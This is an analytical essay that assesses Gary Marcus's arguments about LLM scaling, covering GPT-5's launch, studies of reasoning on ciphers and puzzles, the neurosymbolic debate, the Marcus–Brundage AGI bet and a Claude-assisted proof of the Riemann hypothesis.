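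Users posted more errors within hours. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, people criticized the physics in a live demonstration about the Bernoulli effect. On Polymarket, a betting site, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75 to 14 percent in an hour. More than 3,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT, and the company restored it.

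All this is better evidence of disappointment than of what GPT-5 could do. Polymarket settled its question using a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The petitioners preferred the older model, and many missed its warmer manner. A model can lose such votes and be less liked than an older one while still solving harder problems than its predecessors.

### Marcus's verdict and the press

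On 9 August Marcus published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, which is milder than its title. He had spent about an hour with the model, which answered several of his questions correctly and "only fell apart altogether" when he tried images. He called it "just the latest incremental advance." People had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical improvements over their predecessors, he wrote, but GPT-5 was barely better than the month-old Grok 4. It did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Marcus wrote that the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

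His examples vary in value. GPT-5 mislabelled the parts of a bicycle in a drawing, but defenders pointed out that it was using an older model to generate images. Marcus replied that this was hardly an excuse for a product sold as "fully multimodal." That is a fair complaint about the advertising, but a picture drawn by an older model is weak evidence of how far GPT-5 had come. Chess is a better example. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who tests language models on the game, found that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules, although its training data must have included them many times. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 had scored about 16 percent and GPT-5 about 10, but that comparison was out of date by December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50.

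For a few weeks much of the press agreed with Marcus. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* he collected favourable coverage from CNN, Futurism, The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker. The New Yorker piece was by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that the views of critics like Marcus "seem increasingly moderate." Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment with GPT-5 and the enormous spending on data centres among the signs of a possible AI bubble. Most of these journalists were reacting to the same launch, so their agreement adds little evidence for his views.

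Marcus made his case in a New York Times essay on 3 September, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*. He granted that GPT-5 was a step forward and made things up less often than earlier models, but wrote that it "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam." He also cited Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was, in his view, only moderately better.

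In the second half of the essay, Marcus draws on the cognitive sciences to propose an alternative. He wanted AI systems to maintain world models, meaning internal records of the people and things in a situation and how they relate. A reader of a novel keeps something like this for its characters, and a chess program keeps one for the board. He also wanted developers to build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, because he thinks people are born with some of this knowledge. And he wanted them to stop relying on one mechanism for everything. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation, and Marcus thinks LLMs resemble the fast kind and need to be combined with a symbolic system for the slow kind.

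### The "mirage" study

In his August post, Marcus wrote that a study from Arizona State University was "even worse" news than GPT-5 and "fully vindicates" what he had been saying for nearly 30 years. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It uses an artificial world of four-letter strings and two operations. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which would turn APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the last letter to the front, which would turn APPLE into EAPPL. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

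The models solved every problem of the kind they had trained on. The researchers then held back one combination, the letter shift applied twice, and trained a model on the other three. Although this model had practised the letter shift, it solved only 0.01 percent of problems with the new combination. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because it continued as if the problem used a combination it had trained on. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three-letter or five-letter strings.

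Marcus wrongly told his readers that the team had shown this "even in the latest, greatest models." The study's standard model uses GPT-2's design, cut down to four layers, each 32 units wide. It has about 50,000 parameters outside its vocabulary tables, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and was trained only on letter strings. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with other sizes and asserted that their principles extend to large commercial models, but they offered no test of one beyond an anecdote about Google's Gemini and a leap year.

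They also give a theorem, which in outline is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \Lambda\,\Delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ are the expected errors on the two kinds of data, $\Delta$ measures how different the data are, $\Lambda$ is a positive constant, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training sample grows. The researchers take this inequality to support their view that distribution shift limits what such reasoning can do. But it gives only an upper bound on the test error, which may or may not grow with $\Delta$. A model that generalised perfectly would also satisfy the inequality, so the researchers' case depends on the experiments.

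Those experiments fill a gap in Marcus's argument. His 1998 proof did not cover the transformer, and here small transformers fail much as his copying networks did with odd numbers. The experiments leave open whether a model trained on a large part of the internet, including plenty of ciphers and strings of every length, would fail in the same way. The small models learned a new combination from very few examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that only slightly widens the range of data familiar to the model. The result also suggests why a company that can keep adding data might meet the problem less often over time.

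### Apple's puzzles

Two months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had tested real products in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four puzzles to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made the puzzles gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The other three involved ferrying people across a river, swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

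Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Marcus's post about the results, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, became his most popular.

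The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi test measured whether models would write out long answers. When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution, they did very well with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, though he ran only a few trials.

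The complaint about length has some arithmetic behind it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting all $T$ tokens right is $p^T$. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's count of ten per move. A model that got 99.9 percent of its tokens right would finish without an error only about 8 percent of the time, even if it knew the procedure perfectly. This calculation is rough, as Lawsen noted, because it assumes that a system cannot notice and adapt to its own limits.

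Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones from a revised version and defended the rest. Models failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, far short of any output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, supported each side on one puzzle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved some river puzzles with 100 pairs when given only solvable ones. But it still failed at Hanoi with about eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so long outputs cannot be the whole explanation.

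In 2026 Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as "AI-generated and error-ridden" and written as a joke, but it was right about the river-crossing puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi result held up better, and it supports Marcus's claim that LLMs without tools are unreliable at carrying out long procedures. It does not show that the models cannot find the procedure, since they could write it as a program.

### Was GPT-5 a test of scaling?

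Marcus's August post compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, but compared GPT-5 with a rival product from the month before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the more natural comparison with GPT-4 and found that GPT-5 was a major leap on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from below 40 percent with GPT-4 to above 80 percent with GPT-5. Users had already received most of that gain through GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which made the last step look small.

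METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. METR put GPT-4 at about five minutes and GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. Marcus cited a different METR study that August, which found that models do markedly better on coding benchmarks than in real-world practice. Both findings can be true, because code that passes an automatic test may still need a lot of work before anyone would use it. The two-hour figure therefore probably overstates GPT-5's everyday usefulness, but a more than twentyfold increase on the same kind of task is hard to dismiss.

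Most of this progress did not come from pure scaling, which weakens the claim in the Times. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* explains the change of strategy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved through pretraining, the initial training on text. When larger pretraining runs brought smaller gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. So GPT-5 could hardly show "decisively" what happens when a developer scales up. Marcus's best answer would be that OpenAI would have built a bigger model if bigger models had been worth the money.

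GPT-4.5 is better evidence for that answer. It was the model called Orion in the 2024 leaks, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. It had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI reported that it solved 37 percent of the problems on a hard school mathematics exam, against 9 percent for GPT-4o, and gave wrong answers to 37 percent of a set of short factual questions, against 62 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 87 percent of the mathematics problems. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's and stopped offering it to them in July 2025.

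The bigger model was clearly better but poor value for money. That fits Gwern's expectation that ten times the compute would bring a real but unexciting gain. It also supports Marcus's view that pure scaling was no longer the best way forward, though not the stronger claim that it had stopped working. Grok 4 is harder to interpret because xAI spent much of its extra compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from whether its answers were right.

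### Who gets the credit in 2026

Benchmark scores have since risen steeply. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model in the early 2025 paper that introduced it scored 8 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3 percent.

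In August 2025 Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025's models were much more useful than 2024's. The freelance results make it hard to say the same about 2026, but an agent that falls short on more than half its projects is still unreliable in the way he complains about.

Marcus accepts that AI has improved and gives much of the credit to neurosymbolic methods. He made this argument in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He reasoned that when o3 writes and runs a Python program, a neural network is using a symbolic system, which makes the combination neurosymbolic. The AI researcher François Chollet uses the word the same way. Marcus's main evidence was an xAI chart showing that Grok 4 did far better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without.

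A commenter in a Hacker News thread on *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called the piece "a very funny read" and thought it looked like a surrender. If giving a model Python counts as a victory for Marcus, the commenter wrote, the big companies had been "winning" since 2022. Marcus can fairly answer that he never wanted to abandon neural networks. In 2018 he called deep learning "one tool among many," and running a program is very close to the remedy he has always proposed for the failures of his copying networks.

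The harder question is how much the tools contribute, and tests of one model with and without them give part of the answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports such a test for GPT-5:

| Puzzle | No tools | With web search | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 34.2% | 34.4% | 78.4% |
| N-Queens (placing queens so that none attacks another) | 28.1% | 28.2% | 72.3% |

Using code more than doubled both scores, which is good evidence for Marcus's view that exact procedures belong in programs. But GPT-5 had to write the code. In the same benchmark, the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did worse than GPT-5 on every measure of tool use, so the benefit also depends on the model.

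The chart that pleased Marcus is weaker evidence. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25 percent without tools and 39 percent with them, but the tools included web search, and looking up a fact is not symbolic reasoning. Scores without tools were also rising fast. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent without tools, nearly matching Grok 4's July score with them.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, rejects the whole approach. He has long argued that general methods that use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, and Scientific American quoted him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." The BeyondBench figures are evidence against his view if Python is such an element. But nobody at OpenAI had to program the rules of Hanoi by hand, because the model wrote the code itself. A system like that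 uses symbols, as Marcus wanted, but it learns when and how to use them, which is closer to Sutton's view.

Marcus went further in April 2026, after part of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." As evidence, he pointed to a 3,167-line piece of the code called print.ts, which has 486 branch points and which he described as pattern matching "straight out of classical symbolic AI."

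The leaked file cannot support that conclusion. Programmers who read the code described this part as ordinary control software, which runs the agent's loop, handles interruptions and usage limits, and loads plug-ins. Almost every large program contains many IF-THEN branches, so their presence does not show where an agent's skill comes from. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as combining neural networks with "symbolic reasoning," and restarting an interrupted session is a very weak example of that.

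One could test the claim by keeping the surrounding program fixed and changing the model, or the reverse. Marcus's follow-up post, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, unintentionally suggests what the result might be. It calls Claude Code genuinely impressive, "in particular version 4.6," but that number belongs to the language model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Remote Labor Index gives a similar hint, since Anthropic's table puts its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21 percent, half of Fable 5.2's score. Both systems could use tools, so a better model probably explains much of the difference, although part of the model's improvement may come from better training in tool use.

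The follow-up post also reports an experiment from Tufts University. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of Hanoi 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best of the neural models that control robots directly. On a four-block version it had not trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time, and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus took this as vindication of the Apple paper, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been nearly perfect with five disks, so the robot models' trouble with three blocks must have another cause, perhaps the difficulty of controlling the robot. He acknowledged that the hybrid was built for this one task, whereas Claude Code is useful because it can do many.

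Marcus also classified similar systems differently from post to post. In July 2025 he counted o3 as neurosymbolic because it could run code, and he suggested that reasoning models in general borrow from symbolic methods. GPT-5 also reasons and can run code, yet in August he treated its shortcomings as a failure of pure scaling. He could attribute the errors to the neural part, which is plausible for chess played without a chess program, but then he would also have to separate the neural and symbolic contributions to Claude Code's success. His July post had also said that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks because a neural network still writes the code. Nine months later he called Claude Code the biggest advance since the LLM, although a neural network still writes its code too.

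## The AGI bets and the forecasting record

Marcus has also expressed his doubts as bets and dated forecasts. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted, in a live audio discussion on X, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year." Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Moments later an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus then asked Musk, "Are you in?" in an open letter titled *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

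Musk never replied to that offer or a later one, as Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Musk would probably have lost the bet. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rated his forecast "mostly false," though she found it hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than others. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. In 2025 Musk expected "digital superintelligence" that year or "next year for sure." In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called this the old prediction with a later date, which is nearly right, although the new version leaves out physical work.

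### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior adviser for AGI readiness. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

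Let $p$ be the probability that AI manages eight. Brundage breaks even when

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

He should therefore want the bet only if he thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance. Both men promised to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the loser's money goes, but the ratio stays the same.

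Marcus later warned that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's own beliefs from them. He is right about the arithmetic, since anyone who puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91 percent, whether at 5 percent or 80, should be glad to take Marcus's side.

A panel acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The judges will assess whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has attempted. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because hardware progress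 is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

They also made the mathematics task easier. It originally required AI to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed his concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, but the papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that can be reached from them with a limited amount of reading.

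### The ten tasks in December 2026

Estimates of how many of the ten tasks AI can do are low. Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" manage the reading task at the end of 2025, but certainly not four of the ten. In September 2026 Marcus put the number at "approximately zero." Some newer evidence covers particular tasks. In August, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked its own forecasts about games, logistics, video and mathematics. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes a researcher's attempts to hand parts of their job to AI.

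| Task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Not shown | Taylor credited AI only with reading, and only "perhaps" |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Disputed | Taylor thought it possible; Marcus did not count it |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Not shown | Planned Obsolescence still considered AI agents' writing poor |
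| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Not shown | AI has finished Pokémon games but does badly at harder ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Not shown | Software can check that a case exists, but not so easily that a brief persuades |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown | Claude Code built a working web interface for Epoch AI, with too many errors to use |
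| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Not shown | Same doubts about writing |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not shown | Same doubts about writing |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but an expert guided it |
| Convert mathematical papers into a checkable form | Apparently met | The Riemann proof exists in such a form; the 20-paper test remains |

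"Not shown" is a weaker verdict than "failed," since the judges will ask what is feasible. The game results show how large that difference can be. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June a newer Claude model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But these are old games with many published guides. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents using software built for that game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher, which is far short of learning almost any new game in an afternoon.

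The wording of the code task is also demanding, since "reliably" and "bug-free" would rule out most human programmers. Fable 5.2 still falls short on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Epoch AI researcher gave the web interface a 10 percent chance of success on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50 percent by late 2027.

Marcus and Brundage said that four of the tasks were within reach of ordinary adults, two required experts, and four pushed "the limits of the most proficient humans." The last four in the table demand more than most definitions of AGI do. The journalist Kevin Roose, for example, defines it as AI that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do." The researcher Andrew Critch defines it as AI that could replace people at lower cost in most jobs, with more powerful jobs counting for more. An AI could meet either definition without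 ever writing a prize-winning novel, as almost no people do. Formalising mathematics is less prestigious but still a rare skill. A reader commented under the bet that the books, screenplays and discoveries were verging on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got "a good deal."

The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. But a win for Marcus wouldn't necessarily mean that it hadn't, because AI with seven successes could still be AGI by many people's definitions.

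Brundage also loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If it can write neither the books nor the screenplays, it must complete every other task, including the discovery, for him to win, which is why the events of November 2026 matter to the bet.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number $x$ above 1 has an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. The hypothesis states that the actual number of primes up to $n$ never differs from the number expected from these chances by much more than $\sqrt{n}$. Up to a million, the chances add up to about 78,630 primes, and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

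On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. AI had already proved a weaker form by October. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it fairly clear who did what. Alpöge had been working with Claude for months. He was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the right setting to try them on the real one. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

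He gave one example for mathematicians. In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions replace ordinary numbers. His argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts," operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ steps in the chain for a sum over numbers up to $X$. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

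Alpöge and Claude also wrote out the argument in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The Lean version came to 17.4 million lines. The people who maintain Lean and its library, mathlib, confirmed that the proof is correct. Aaronson noted that past bugs in Lean had let through proofs of 0 = 1, but that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. He expected mathematicians to take years to understand the ideas for themselves.

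Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but he thought people were misreading it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone, and real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. The work depended on Lean and mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people built over years. Medicine, biology and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an astonishing use of brute force "that didn't generalize to all that much else."

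He is right about Alpöge's role, and Alpöge's own account supports him. He also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. That claim is weaker, because Alpöge's statement describes "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" and calls one ingredient of the toy problem "new and shocking."

The comparison with Deep Blue isn't convincing either, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write software and answer legal questions. Lean is the specialised part, and it checked the steps. A model can learn a lot from having its mistakes rejected, but a checker does not propose a chain of theta lifts. Mathlib also didn't contain most of what the proof needed, since the finished code is about eight times as long as the library.

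Marcus's best argument is that a computer can verify a mathematical proof but not a business plan or a cancer treatment. He had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accepts much the same premise but draws a far more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test," including making better AI.

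So the two men disagree about how much of what matters is testable. AI research produces scores that a machine can read, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but a good score does not always mean a useful system, as GPT-5's coding results suggested. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It is therefore much harder to argue that this problem just happened to suit AI, as might have been true of the famous problems it solved earlier. A week before, forecasters had expected this result around 2035.

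The proof probably doesn't satisfy the bet's discovery task. Months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician is more than "little or no human involvement," and the judges would also have to accept a theorem as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. The large set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October might involve less human help, but Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained with good reason that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. He allowed that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data.

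Litt's experience suggests caution about the remaining year. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that AI would not independently write papers worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2030. He conceded in August 2026, before it had happened, because he expected it very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said that the models were still good at only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do." He had expected them to need the skills they lacked, but their superhuman abilities in other areas often made up for those gaps. This is a problem for Marcus, who tends to argue that AI will not achieve a result because it lacks some human ability.

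The proof is better evidence on the formalising task, because the softened version covers only papers close to existing libraries and Alpöge and Claude built far beyond mathlib. There is still some doubt, because a system that formalises its own argument can choose steps that suit Lean, while human authors leave gaps for the reader to fill. The task also allows no failures among the 20 papers.

### Who is likely to win

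In January 2025, long before the mathematics of 2026, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was 23 June 2028, about six months after the bet ends. Forecasts ranged from November 2026 to March 2032, however, and the question's criteria differ from the bet's.

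Neither man has changed his position. In 2025 Brundage predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027." Marcus still said in September 2026 that AI had solved almost none of the tasks.

Marcus remains the favourite, mainly because so many things have to go right for Brundage. Suppose AI fails at the books and screenplays but has a 90 percent chance at each of the other eight tasks. If those chances were independent, it would succeed at all eight only 43 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, because one much better model could raise them all, which is Brundage's best hope.

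### The predictions for 2025

The day after announcing the bet, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which made 17 forecasts with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct.

The score is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 17 predictions were that little would change. Marcus predicted, for example, that copyright lawsuits would continue, models would still make things up, and AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. As a reader pointed out, losing even 5 percent of jobs in a year would have been a huge economic shock.

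A few forecasts did contradict what prominent people were saying. Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive and that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks, which Taylor also graded as correct. He expected companies to hype AI agents endlessly while the agents stayed unreliable outside narrow uses. Marc Benioff of Salesforce was promising a "digital labor revolution." Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, sided with Marcus, whom he had interviewed. He described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. He thought programming was the exception, and that other kinds of work had nothing like Claude Code.

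The less confident forecasts are harder to grade. Marcus thought there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, meaning one the community would judge a huge leap. Many users would say he was right, but judged by benchmark gains over GPT-4, he was wrong. He also forecast, with medium confidence, that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent. Whether it did depends on whether a language model running Python counts as neurosymbolic.

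### OpenAI as the next WeWork

Marcus's least accurate forecasts have been about what investors would pay. In his April 2024 post on diminishing returns, he suggested that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation might be a "WeWork moment." Investors had valued WeWork, which rented out shared offices, at $47 billion in 2019, and it went bankrupt four years later. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion, and Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors." In October 2025, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $500 billion, nearly six times the April 2024 figure.

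His doubts about OpenAI's business are still reasonable. He noted at the end of 2024 that the company expected no profit until at least 2029. In September 2026 he reposted a critic's remark that it was "structurally unprofitable" and had signed agreements to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030. Such large commitments could ruin a company whose revenue disappointed, and WeWork was also worth a great deal shortly before it collapsed. But Marcus gave no date for OpenAI's collapse, so no valuation could ever prove him wrong. His later prediction that people will remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" is nearly as hard to test, because he allowed that valuations might rise before they fall.

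### Scoring 2,218 claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a March 2026 project by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March. The repository, marcus-claims-dataset, is public. Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that the evidence could settle, and he did best when he was specific and technical, such as when he identified a particular fault. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims separately and agreed about two large groups, his warnings about security flaws and his predictions of a bubble. On Hacker News, a reader noted that the analysis found him wrong about the bubble, and called "it's all gonna crash" the main thing he was known for.

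No person checked the verdicts. The headline results rest on Claude's own judgement, with no published table of the evidence for each verdict. ChatGPT's separate scoring grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies. One critic asked why OpenAI's blog would ever confirm a complaint about OpenAI. Goldblatt conceded in the discussion that having a language model judge claims about language models was somewhat circular, said he had no clean answer, and invited people to check the verdicts themselves.

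Even with better judges, the dataset would have a counting problem, because it scores each claim separately. A writer who says in a hundred posts that chatbots make things up can be marked correct a hundred times, while a mistaken forecast about the whole industry counts as only one error. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true detail would earn less credit when Marcus had used it to support a false conclusion. That would test him more fairly, since hardly anyone disputes that the models make mistakes, and his critics object mostly to what he concludes from them.
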